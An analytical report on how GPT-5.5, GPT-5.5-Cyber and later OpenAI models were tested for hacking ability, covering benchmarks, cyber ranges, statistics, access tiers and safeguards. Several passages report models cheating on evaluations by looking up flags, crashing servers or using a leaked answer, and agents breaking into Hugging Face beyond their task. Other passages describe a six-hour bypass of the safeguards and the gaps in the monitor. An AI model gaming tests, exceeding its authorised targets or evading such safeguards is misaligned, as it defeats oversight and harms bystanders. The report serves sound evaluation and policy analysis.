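CAISI did not keep the hacking benchmark in its May report secret, so the criticism that nobody else can reproduce its results mostly doesn't apply to that benchmark. CAISI listed only two of the report's nine benchmarks as held out, meaning that it keeps the tasks from the public. One is PortBench, its own test of rewriting programs in another programming language. The other is the "semi-private" set of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning whose tasks a few outside parties may have seen.

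In July, CAISI explicitly called the hacking benchmark, CTF-Archive-Diamond, public. The underlying puzzles are also public, and pwn.college's *CTF Archive* page describes the collection as open source and links to the files. Some reports called the benchmark private, which is understandable because CAISI wrote in May that its evaluations "include non-public benchmarks" and put this one in the same chart as the two held-out sets. CAISI grouped the three because DeepSeek had not reported results on any of them.

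An outsider can therefore get the puzzles and the agent software and apply the same token budget. But neither CAISI report lists the 285 puzzles used or explains how CAISI chose them from the larger collection. Small differences in set-up also affect scores. CAISI tends to report lower scores than other evaluators on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming benchmark, and thinks this is probably because of its instructions to the model, its agent software and its budget. Someone who repeated the hacking test would probably get the same ranking of models but not exactly 71%.

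The larger obstacle to checking CAISI's hacking score for GPT-5.5 is access to the model. CAISI tested it with the system-level safeguards off, while an ordinary customer would have requests blocked and get a lower score. CAISI's score for DeepSeek V4 Pro is easier to check because that model is open-weight, so anyone with enough hardware can download and run it.

Outsiders cannot repeat the tests CAISI ran before GPT-5.5's release because OpenAI did not name the benchmarks or give the scores, and the public does not have the checkpoints. The criticism is also partly valid for the overall score, because ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning test in the May results and so appears to account for a fifth of the weight.

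CAISI has a good reason to keep some tests private. Once a puzzle and its solution are online, a model may have learned the answer in training. In May, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro looked about as capable as two-month-old models on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, but closer to eight-month-old models on CAISI's own selection. CAISI said it had committed to its selection before seeing the results, but outsiders can't verify this.

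Models can also look up answers during a test. When CAISI searched the records of its earlier evaluations, it found models using the internet to find flags and walkthroughs for Cybench puzzles. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* reports that at least 0.3% of Cybench runs succeeded through such cheating. Models also found a Cybench answer that CAISI had accidentally left in a configuration file. On CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known flaws, at least 4.8% of runs succeeded because the model crashed the server with a flood of traffic or a similar crude attack instead of using the intended flaw. This would not work on most capture-the-flag tasks, because a model can't retrieve the flag from a crashed server.

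CAISI has not published a cheating rate for CTF-Archive-Diamond, but even a rate ten times the Cybench figure would explain only a small part of GPT-5.5's 25-point lead over Opus 4.6. Solutions memorised in training are a more serious concern, because recalling them leaves no search in the record. Both models could have seen the same solutions, but not necessarily to the same extent. The best evidence against memorisation as the main explanation comes from PortBench, which CAISI considers uncontaminated. GPT-5.5 also led Opus 4.6 there, by 78% to 60%, although PortBench tests programming, not hacking.

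## Simulated attacks and bug hunts by other testers

UK AISI, the security firm Irregular and OpenAI ran longer tests that resemble a real intrusion more closely than CAISI's puzzles do. Some used simulated networks and others used real software. All of these tests were run on GPT-5.5, not GPT-5.5-Cyber.

### A 32-step attack on a company network

UK AISI's best-known cyber range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network with about 20 machines on four subnets (separate sections of the network). The model starts inside the network but has no passwords. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, it has to find weak points, steal login details, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database. UK AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The weaknesses are ordinary ones, such as unpatched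 software, careless configuration and reused passwords.

Each run has a limit of 100 million tokens. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a run of that length with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85, far less than 20 hours of an expert's time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished the range when limited to fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have concluded that no model could finish it.

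The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in April that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulated attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 was the second, but accounts differ on how often it succeeded. OpenAI reported 1 of 10 when it released the model on 23 April. Axios and The Decoder reported 2 of 10 when AISI published its results a week later. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave 3 of 10 in May, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gave 2 of 10 in July. None of these accounts explains the differences. AISI did explain that Mythos Preview's result rose from 3 of 10 to 6 of 10 in May because the institute had received a newer checkpoint of the model.

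Ten runs are too few to settle much. One standard way to find the success rates that are compatible with k successes in n runs is the 95% Wilson interval:

(k + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(k(n − k)/n + 0.96)) / (n + 3.84)

For 2 successes in 10 runs, the formula gives (3.92 ± 1.96 × 1.6) / 13.84, or roughly 6% to 51%. The table's ranges for the other results come from the same formula.

| Model | Account | Runs finished | 95% interval |
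|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI, April | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| GPT-5.5 | Axios, May | 2 of 10 | 6–51% |
| GPT-5.5 | AISI, May | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview | AI Security Institute, April | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | AISI, May | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, July | 7 of 10 | 40–89% |

A model that finishes the range 20% of the time would score one, two or three out of ten in about 77% of such tests. Chance alone could produce all of GPT-5.5's figures, and could easily produce the one-run gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview that the press reported. Even the rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of a better checkpoint. If nine successes were distributed randomly among twenty runs, a split at least that uneven would occur about 37% of the time.

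The average number of steps completed is more informative than the number of finished runs, because a run that fails at step 30 counts for more than one that fails at step 5. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps in April, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. GPT-5.5 also averaged about 22, according to a UK AISI chart reproduced by The Decoder. These averages suggest that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were roughly level, although some steps are much harder than others.

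The two models also had similar success rates on UK AISI's expert-level puzzles. The Decoder reported averages of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, a difference within the margin of error.

UK AISI also used a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. GPT-5.5 and the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview both got stuck in the ordinary computer network that leads to the industrial equipment, so their failure shows little about how well they could attack the equipment itself. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which strengthens the evidence from The Last Ones that the model had improved between checkpoints.

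### How fast the solvable tasks are getting longer

UK AISI also measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. It timed experts on more than a third of the puzzles in its collection and used expert estimates for the rest. From each model's success rates, it then calculates a time horizon, which is the length of task that the model would complete 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

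In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, which raised the implied yearly growth from about 2.8 times to about 5.9 times. Leaving out any single model keeps the revised estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Figures from METR, a nonprofit that measures time horizons for software engineering, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

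Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. UK AISI could not tell whether they were an exception or the start of faster progress. It also could not measure how far above the trends they were, because its tasks were too short. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit. AISI would need longer tasks to find where either model starts to fail or to rank the two.

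UK AISI kept the limit low, at 2.5 million tokens per task, so that it could compare new models with old ones. Without a limit, the success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon. But a low limit hides some of the progress, because newer models make better use of a large budget. AISI later found that, for models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third. At the larger budget, the time horizon of the best models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

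The doubling times are therefore good evidence that hacking ability was growing within months, but their exact length depends partly on how much computing the testers paid for. They also come from self-contained puzzles, so they may not hold for whole intrusions.

### OpenAI's own simulated networks

OpenAI's internal cyber range has 15 scenarios. In one, the model breaks into a web application, steals valid login details and changes access rules. In another, it downloads a server's program from an internal code store, reverse-engineers it to find a flaw and exploits that flaw to get into the server.

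GPT-5.5 failed only one of the 15 scenarios, which its two predecessors had also failed. That scenario requires the model to forge a trusted security certificate and corrupt the system that translates names into network addresses, so that it can intercept traffic and steal a key. GPT-5.5 passed two scenarios that both older models had failed. In one, it had to find the network's detection rules and attack without breaking too many at once, or the defences would temporarily lock it out.

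The 14 passes are less impressive than they sound, because OpenAI gave the model 16 tries at each scenario and counted a single success as a pass. A model that succeeded on 10% of its tries at every scenario would have a 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%, chance of passing each one. It would pass about 12 of the 15 on average, the same as GPT-5.3-Codex's score. Even at just over 4% per try, a model would pass half the time. OpenAI did not publish success rates per try, so GPT-5.5 may have succeeded reliably on most scenarios or passed several of them with a single lucky try.

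Whether this scoring is too generous depends on the target. An attacker inside an unmonitored network can try 16 times, but in a well-monitored one the first failure may alert someone. OpenAI was stricter on CVE-Bench, its test on web applications, where it scored single attempts. One reason it gave was that a consistent model may be better able to avoid systems that look for repeated attacks. GPT-5.5 did only slightly better than earlier models on that test.

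### Irregular's long scenarios

The company Irregular tests AI models for hacking ability and works with their developers. Its CyScenarioBench consists of long attack scenarios in which the model has to plan, adapt and recover when something goes wrong. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 solved 7 of the 11 scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 26%. GPT-5.4 had solved 5, with an average of 9%.

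If the averages cover all 11 scenarios, GPT-5.5 succeeded in about 41% of its tries at the scenarios it could solve (0.26 × 11 / 7), and GPT-5.4 in about 20%. GPT-5.5 could also do a few things that GPT-5.4 couldn't, but the doubled success rate was the larger change. Each GPT-5.4 success also cost 2.7 times as much. A count of solved scenarios leaves out reliability and cost, which matter to anyone who wants to attack many targets.

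Irregular concluded that GPT-5.5 would significantly help a novice or a moderately skilled hacker and could sometimes help a highly skilled one. It saw the model complete some tasks that require niche knowledge most experts lack. Its conclusion sounds more worrying than the "marginal increase" that CAISI's specialists saw because Irregular described how much the model helps in total, while the specialists compared it with GPT-5.3-Codex.

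Irregular found that GPT-5.5 was weak at operational security, the precautions that keep an attacker from being noticed or identified. On Irregular's shorter, single-skill tests, the model succeeded 98% of the time at simulated network attacks and 92% of the time at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only 54% of the time at evading detection.

### Bug hunts in real software

OpenAI's VulnLMP test gave GPT-5.5 the source code of widely used, well-defended programs, including browsers. It also gave the model software that let it pursue many lines of investigation at once for days. There was no guarantee that it would have any flaws to find, unlike in a simulated network, where the testers plant them.

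The grading separates flaws that only crash a program from flaws an attacker can use. Crashes are common, and most are useless for taking over a machine, so OpenAI treated a crash only as a lead. For anything stronger, it wanted a repeatable demonstration in which the model controlled the effect, for example by reading memory it should not see, changing data or redirecting what the program does next. Hackers call these abilities primitives, and a full exploit chain combines enough of them to defeat every layer of protection.

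GPT-5.5 sustained its research for several days, reproduced crashes and analyzed their causes. In its best runs, it found credible memory flaws in well-defended programs and built working exploit primitives from some of them, but it did not produce a complete exploit. OpenAI later reported that GPT-5.6 Sol built a primitive from a flaw that GPT-5.5 could only use to cause a crash. So in at least one case, GPT-5.5's own limits kept it from getting further.

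VulnLMP is the most realistic of OpenAI's tests for GPT-5.5 and also the hardest to assess from outside. OpenAI did not disclose which programs it used, how many leads there were or how much computing the test took. It wrote that the campaigns were "supervised and redirected over time", so the model may not have chosen every direction itself. OpenAI had retired VulnLMP by the time it tested GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, and it limited human help more strictly in those later tests. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), experts could supervise the model for safety and check its results, but could not give it ideas or steer its research.

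Irregular's later results show that GPT-5.5 could find serious flaws in real products. In Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark, models try to break current, off-the-shelf software and hardware that has no planted flaws. GPT-5.5 solved 11 of 205 challenges (about 5%) and none of the hardest. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 and found previously unknown, high-impact flaws in widely used systems, but OpenAI noted that GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe of these. Even a low success rate can matter, because an attacker may need only one such flaw.

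### Why OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High and not Critical

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to hacking on a larger scale. The model can do this by automating either complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that are useful in real operations.

The bar for Critical is higher, and a model can also meet it in either of two ways. The first is being able, without human help, to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them. The second is being able to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal.

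OpenAI decided that GPT-5.5 met neither description of Critical. In the bug hunts, the model produced no working exploit of critical severity for any program in its standard configuration. The 14 passes on the internal range could be evidence that the model can carry out complete attacks, but OpenAI credited them to persistence and pointed to the model's limited success with new vulnerabilities in other tests. Results on UK AISI's range could not have justified a Critical rating either, because its simulated network is poorly defended.

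The High rating fits the published evidence. FrontierCyber's real flaws are useful vulnerabilities that the model found by itself, and nobody reported a complete GPT-5.5 exploit against a well-defended system. But OpenAI had to infer the model's limits from failures, which show only that the model did not succeed with the time, tools and tokens it had. The framework also leaves room for judgement because OpenAI did not specify how many systems count as "many".

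GPT-6 Astra carried out the kind of attacks OpenAI was looking for, and OpenAI reported nothing comparable for GPT-5.5. In August OpenAI said that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and by 1 September it had decided that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a complete attack on a well-defended browser. When the browser opened a web page file that Astra had built, the attack escaped the browser's sandbox (the barrier between a web page and the rest of the machine) and ran commands on the computer. Astra also combined several flaws in an operating system to go from an ordinary account to full control.

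Irregular also tested Astra, with less alarming results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra found many serious flaws but made no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Its browser exploit worked with the content sandbox switched off. Someone who had seen only Irregular's results might have rated Astra High. This is a reason for caution about GPT-5.5, whose rating depended on OpenAI not finding a complete exploit in the programs it happened to test.

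### The leading models by August 2026

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and published the results on 23 July, with an update on 12 August. They reported that the most capable American models now reached step 28.5 of The Last Ones on average, compared with about 22 for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview in April. Four publicly released closed-weight models, which outsiders can use only through their developers, had finished the range, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. The evaluators had switched off the system-level safeguards on the American models.

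The leading models had also become better at building exploits. CAISI had given GPT-5.5 about 41% on ExploitBench, a test of Chrome flaws. The Decoder reported that the leading American models averaged 76.2% on the same test. On average, they achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code, on 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 scored 32% and did not achieve that outcome on any flaw.

On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. OpenAI had first reported the same number of finished runs for GPT-5.5, but Kimi K3's average was closer to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which had reached step 16. The comparison is rough because the way Kimi K3 was hosted limited the evaluators to a few tests, and they called their assessment preliminary.

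Kimi K3's single success still matters because its developer, Moonshot, no longer controls who uses the model. TechInformed reported that Moonshot later released the weights, and it can't monitor or withdraw the copies. In the tests, the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting exploits or network attacks. In April, the only two models known to have finished The Last Ones belonged to Anthropic and OpenAI, which could cut off anyone who misused them.

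In July, before testing Kimi K3, AISI estimated that the best downloadable models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. By that estimate, restricting access to a strong hacking model gives defenders only months to prepare.

### What the simulated networks leave out

The Last Ones has no defenders watching the network and no security software that interferes with an attack, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. UK AISI therefore concluded from GPT-5.5's success only that the model might be able to attack small company networks with weak security, including little monitoring and slow responses, by itself once someone had given it access.

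Another UK AISI range, Doing Life, provides some evidence of how much defences would help. It has anti-virus software on every machine and outdated network protocols switched off. OpenAI described the 23-step range as about as difficult overall as The Last Ones. Despite these defences, GPT-5.5 got to step 21 in 1 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3 of 10, but neither finished. It is less clear how the models would have done against a security team that noticed them and started disconnecting machines.

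Alarms would probably matter more. On Irregular's evasion tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 54% of the time and the much stronger GPT-6 Astra 52%. Over the same period, success at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 92% to 100%, and the average on the long scenarios more than doubled. A range that ignores alarms therefore measures the skills that are improving but not the ability to stay hidden, which hasn't improved. GPT-5.5 did pass OpenAI's scenario with detection rules, but it had 16 tries, and a real security team would do more than lock an intruder out temporarily.

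The model also starts with a connection to the internal network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain, perhaps with a stolen password or a deceptive email. This is a large gap in the evidence on attacks that AI carries out entirely by itself, but it matters much less if a human criminal gets in and then hands over to the model. The AI Security Institute warned about this kind of partnership, in which attackers direct models and give them network access.

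The designers of a range also make sure that a complete path to the goal exists. This favours a persistent model like GPT-5.5, because there is always a route for it to find. Real company networks are larger, and a model would have to work out which of thousands of machines were worth attacking.

Other features of the tests make the models look weaker than they might be in practice. Performance on The Last Ones was still improving when runs reached 100 million tokens, and an attacker could pay for more. The models also had no experienced hacker to help when they got stuck.

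Some successes may not be genuine, however. In July AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

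## How GPT-5.5-Cyber differed from GPT-5.5

Test results for GPT-5.5 apply to GPT-5.5-Cyber only to the extent that the two models are alike. In May 2026 they were about equally capable and differed mainly in which requests they would carry out. In June OpenAI released a second model named GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it described as more capable too.

### Three levels of access

When the preview opened on 7 May, OpenAI offered three levels of access for security work.

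| Access level | What changes | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, default | Standard safeguards | General work and programming |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Fewer blocked requests for verified defenders | Reviewing code, sorting vulnerability reports, analysing malware, writing detection rules, checking patches |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | The most permissive behaviour, with stricter verification and account controls | Red-teaming, penetration testing, trying out exploits in a controlled setting |

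Penetration testing means trying to break into a system with its owner's permission.

Trusted Access mainly loosens the classifiers that screen a user's conversations with GPT-5.5, whereas GPT-5.5-Cyber is a separately trained model. Looser classifiers help little when the model itself refuses a request, so OpenAI recommended GPT-5.5-Cyber only to people whose authorised work still ran into refusals under Trusted Access.

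The Cyber Frontier Risk Council, a group of outside experts, advised OpenAI on where to set these limits. The council said that many kinds of vulnerability research should stay open to ordinary users working on their own systems, on open-source code or in a lab, as long as the result is defensive, such as a tested patch. It considered other work too sensitive for general release but important for verified defenders.

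OpenAI published two pairs of answers to show the difference. In the first pair, a user wants to check that a repair works for a published flaw in a popular tool for building websites. The user asks for a proof of concept, a small program that demonstrates the flaw by exploiting it. By default, either the system flags the chat and points the user to Trusted Access, or GPT-5.5 declines and offers safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. With Trusted Access, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

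In the second pair, the user asks the model to try the exploit on a named live system by running a harmless command there. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declines but offers to help check systems the user owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber builds a tool to attack the named system and record the results. In the published answer, it had used the tool to break into the practice server but had not run it against the live system.

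The user in this example offers no proof of permission to attack the target. OpenAI said its safeguards would continue to block the exploitation of other people's systems, but a request to attack one's own server can look exactly like a request to attack someone else's. OpenAI has to establish most of what the user is authorized to attack when it vets them and agrees what they may do, before they send any requests.

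### More permissive, but not more capable

OpenAI wrote that the May preview was "primarily trained to be more permissive on security-related tasks" and was not meant to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5. OpenAI did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber test. These statements are fairly credible because companies usually have a reason to call a new product stronger, although OpenAI also had a reason to reassure officials.

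If OpenAI was right, testers could infer most of the preview's capabilities from GPT-5.5. CAISI already had a version of GPT-5.5 with reduced refusals in April, which probably resembled the preview more closely than the ordinary model did. Repeating the hacking puzzles on the preview would have been a worthwhile check but probably would not have produced surprising results.

The preview was still more dangerous than default GPT-5.5 if an attacker got access to it, because the attacker could often get help without first having to get around the refusals they would meet in GPT-5.5. That gave testers different questions to answer: who could get access, what the model would still refuse to do for them, and whether OpenAI would notice misuse.

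Testers can investigate all of this, though not with capture-the-flag puzzles. They could apply for access under a false identity, try to take over a vetted account, or disguise forbidden requests as authorised work. They could also simulate an attack through an approved account and time how long OpenAI takes to intervene. Neither CAISI nor OpenAI has published results from such tests of GPT-5.5-Cyber.

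The best public figure on GPT-5.5-Cyber's refusals comes from OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), which introduced the model's successor in August. In an internal OpenAI test, GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% of requests for advanced techniques, such as getting past a login or combining exploits. Security researchers had complained of persistent refusals, and OpenAI treated the low rate as a fault to correct.

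The "permissive" model still refused more than four in ten of these requests. If CAISI received the same model as customers, its specialists would also have met refusals and may have needed a further modified version to measure the model's full ability. The 57.3% figure is limited evidence because it counts responses, not working attacks, and OpenAI did not say whether it had tested the May or June version.

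### Safeguards from sign-up to suspension

OpenAI requires applicants for Trusted Access to prove their identity, and those with greater access need a login that resists phishing (tricking someone into giving up their password). Login security matters because a thief who takes over a vetted account also gets its looser safeguards. From 1 June, individuals who used the most permissive models had to turn on Advanced Account Security, while organisations could instead attest that their own login system resisted phishing. In August, OpenAI told all individual members of the programme to adopt hardware security keys, physical devices that confirm a login, from 1 September.

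The next protection is the model's own training. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to refuse requests that clearly enable unauthorised or destructive acts, such as deploying malware or stealing passwords and data. It then measured how often the model followed OpenAI's policy on deliberately hard cases. Failure rates in ordinary use should be much lower. On cases drawn from real use, GPT-5.5 followed the policy 92.8% of the time, compared with 96.4% for GPT-5.4, so the failure rate doubled to 7.2%. On artificial cases the two models were about level, at 97.5% and 97.3%. OpenAI did not explain the drop on real requests, but it had also been training the model to cut unnecessary refusals, which may have made it less accurate on them.

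A two-stage monitor checks conversations as they happen. A fast classifier checks whether the content concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a second model identifies the kind of threat the answer poses and blocks it if the risk is too high. This limits the slower, more careful check to the conversations that need it, but a request that gets past the first classifier is never checked by the second model.

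For users without Trusted Access, the monitor also restricts large-scale automated vulnerability research and the building of exploit chains. Defenders do both, so OpenAI limited them to vetted users instead of banning them. Because the filter is weaker for vetted users, a dishonest user who passes vetting can make requests that the monitor would otherwise have stopped.

The last layer works on accounts. When an account passes a set risk threshold, OpenAI can send it for automated review and sometimes human review. Reviewers look at the account's overall potential for misuse and the user's apparent intent. OpenAI can then monitor the account more closely, tighten its filters, invite the user to apply for Trusted Access, or suspend or ban the account. Account review can detect a pattern that no single message reveals. OpenAI called it a "coarse tool", and it can also catch innocent people,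 since a penetration tester's account may look much like a criminal's. It also tends to act late, because a pattern takes time to appear, and it can't take back an exploit that the user has already copied.

UK AISI's experts bypassed GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards after six hours of work, and a configuration problem then prevented them from verifying OpenAI's final fix. OpenAI ran separate campaigns with outside experts and reported that the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak those experts had found. The two results are compatible, because blocking known attacks does not show how well the safeguards would work against new ones.

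Six hours is little time for a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service. A real attacker might need longer, because OpenAI could ban their accounts while they experimented, and OpenAI did not say whether UK AISI's team had to work around bans. An attacker with a vetted GPT-5.5-Cyber account would need a jailbreak for fewer requests, so identity checks and account reviews matter more for that model, but neither set of tests covered them.

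### The more capable version of June

On 22 June OpenAI released what it called the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, still only to trusted defenders. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), which announced the release, called the May model a "permissive-only preview", described the new one as both more permissive and more capable, and reported scores on three tests.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 (%) | GPT-5.5-Cyber, June (%) | Ratio of the odds of success |
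|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce known vulnerabilities | 81.8 | 85.6 | 1.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Find vulnerabilities in complex software and write proofs of concept | 63.1 | 69.8 | 1.4 |
| ExploitGym | Turn known vulnerabilities into exploits that run an attacker's code | 25.95 | 39.5 | 1.9 |

CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in the affected software. Defenders need this skill to confirm that a bug report is real and, later, that a patch has fixed the problem. A high score does not show that a model can find unknown flaws or use them to take over a machine.

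OpenAI's headline figure was GPT-5.5-Cyber's 85.6% score on CyberGym, the highest OpenAI had measured for a single model. This was a modest improvement on GPT-5.5's 81.8%, reducing the failure rate by about a fifth. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*, which is 1.8 points below GPT-5.5-Cyber.

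The ExploitGym result is more important for judging the danger. The last column of the table gives the June version's odds of success divided by GPT-5.5's. For ExploitGym, this is (0.395 / 0.605) / (0.2595 / 0.7405), or about 1.9. By this measure, the June version improved most at building exploits.

Some of the gain may come from fewer refusals. OpenAI did not say which safeguards were active when it ran GPT-5.5 on these tests. If GPT-5.5 refused some of the exploit tasks, a model that refused fewer would score higher even if it were no more capable. OpenAI did not publish results for a reduced-refusal version of GPT-5.5, which would show how much of the gain came from fewer refusals.

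Tests of the May version therefore do not cover the June one. The argument for inferring the preview's ability from GPT-5.5 was that OpenAI had not tried to make the preview more capable, but OpenAI did try to make the June version more capable. Scores from May would probably understate the June model's ability, above all in building exploits. Results on refusals might not carry over either, because the later training also changed how the model handles them. Readers of a claim that the government "tested GPT-5.5-Cyber" would need to know the date or the checkpoint to judge what the results show.

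In its June announcement, OpenAI described its continuing talks with the US government and cited "continued collaboration" with CAISI on pre-deployment testing for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber. This is a second company statement, after Lehane's post of 5 May, and it makes it more likely that CAISI tested a Cyber version. But the wording could refer to the May preview, the June release or both, and OpenAI gave no findings.

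### GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber

In August OpenAI reorganised its access levels under Daybreak, its wider cyber defence programme. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general models without the system-level filters, and Daybreak Red gives them the specially trained Cyber models. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6-Cyber for Red users on 10 August. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from all the leading models at the time.

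OpenAI ran the new models on its test of advanced requests. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5% of them with its filters on and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue, with the filters removed. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the retrained model, completed 95.0%. Removing the filters made almost no difference, so nearly all of Sol's refusals on these requests came from its training. Specialists whose work consists of such requests would therefore need the retrained model.

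One of OpenAI's examples shows how far the limits had moved since May. A user asked for a tool that reads a browser's stored cookies without triggering the operating system's permission prompts. GPT-5.5-Cyber refused, and GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. Penetration testers have a legitimate use for such a tool, but cookies often keep people logged in to websites, so the request comes close to the credential theft that OpenAI promised in May to keep blocking.

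GPT-5.6-Cyber, which had specialised training, beat the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on ExploitGym and at finding severe new flaws in open-source software. It did worse on a test that combined finding vulnerabilities with reporting them, which OpenAI attributed to shorter and less detailed reports. On ExploitBench, the test of Chrome flaws that CAISI also uses, Sol did best under the standard limit of 300 turns, and the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600. A tester who had measured only Sol could therefore have overestimated or underestimated GPT-5.6-Cyber.

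OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's V8 component, which together let an attacker get past one of V8's internal barriers. Google fixed the high-severity flaw after OpenAI reported it. The model also found more than 400 flaws in one operating system's kernel that could give an ordinary user greater control. OpenAI rated the model High, not Critical, the same rating it gave GPT-5.6 Sol.

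GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra, followed on 5 November, and OpenAI rated it Critical too. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reported OpenAI's claim that it beat Astra on most cyber tasks. Researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser and to build working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. That was more than five times as many Linux exploits as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol.

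Irregular saw a smaller difference. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that Irregular found GPT-6 Cyber and Astra broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long, multi-step tasks. Neither model got past fully hardened targets.

OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only targets that a researcher has authorised. In July, agents in OpenAI's own test environments had broken into the AI company Hugging Face while pursuing an assigned task. OpenAI then built a test in which the model gets a difficult assignment surrounded by services that are easy to break into but off limits. Without safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked an off-limits service in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. With those instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked none.

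This is good evidence of progress on a problem that vetting users cannot solve, because an honest, authorised user can still set off an attack on a bystander. But the test resembles the incident that prompted it, so a model might pass it and still misjudge the limits of its task in a messier setting, such as when two companies share a server.

The public record of government testing is thinner for these models than for GPT-5.5. OpenAI mentioned no government testing when it announced GPT-5.6-Cyber, and promised a system card later. In November, it published a system card with its announcement *GPT‑6 Cyber*. Riley reports that the card names Irregular as an outside tester, but doesn't mention a government body. That is weak evidence that no government tested the model, since a short news story like Riley's leaves out most of a system card.

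UK AISI did test the general model that GPT-6 Cyber is based on. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes attacks on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and the evaluators disabled the models' cyber safeguards. If Irregular was right that GPT-6 Cyber and Astra are close in ability, the results are a reasonable guide to GPT-6 Cyber's skill, but not to who can access it.

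OpenAI's *Daybreak Red*, a page of instructions for developers, gives a single "latest" name for the company's most advanced Cyber models. At the time, that name pointed to GPT-5.6-Cyber. When OpenAI points it to a newer model, customers who use the name get that model without changing their software, so they may not always notice the switch. A government test of one version would not automatically cover the version those customers used afterwards.

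### Wide access or a small circle

OpenAI and Anthropic responded differently to the same danger. OpenAI planned to extend Trusted Access to thousands of verified individuals, as The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic's Mythos* noted. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations it chose.

OpenAI's case starts from the large number of people who have systems to defend. Criminals attack hospitals, water utilities and small software projects, most of which would never be on a list of 50. OpenAI preferred to set conditions that any legitimate defender could meet, rather than "centrally decide who is allowed to defend themselves". It also expected attackers to get similar tools soon. UK AISI's estimate that downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones supports this.

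Many weaknesses are also local to one organisation, like those in UK AISI's simulated company network. A software maker such as Microsoft can't correct reused passwords on another organisation's network, so someone inside each organisation has to find and fix such weaknesses. Smaller organisations can't use a model for this if only the largest companies have access to it.

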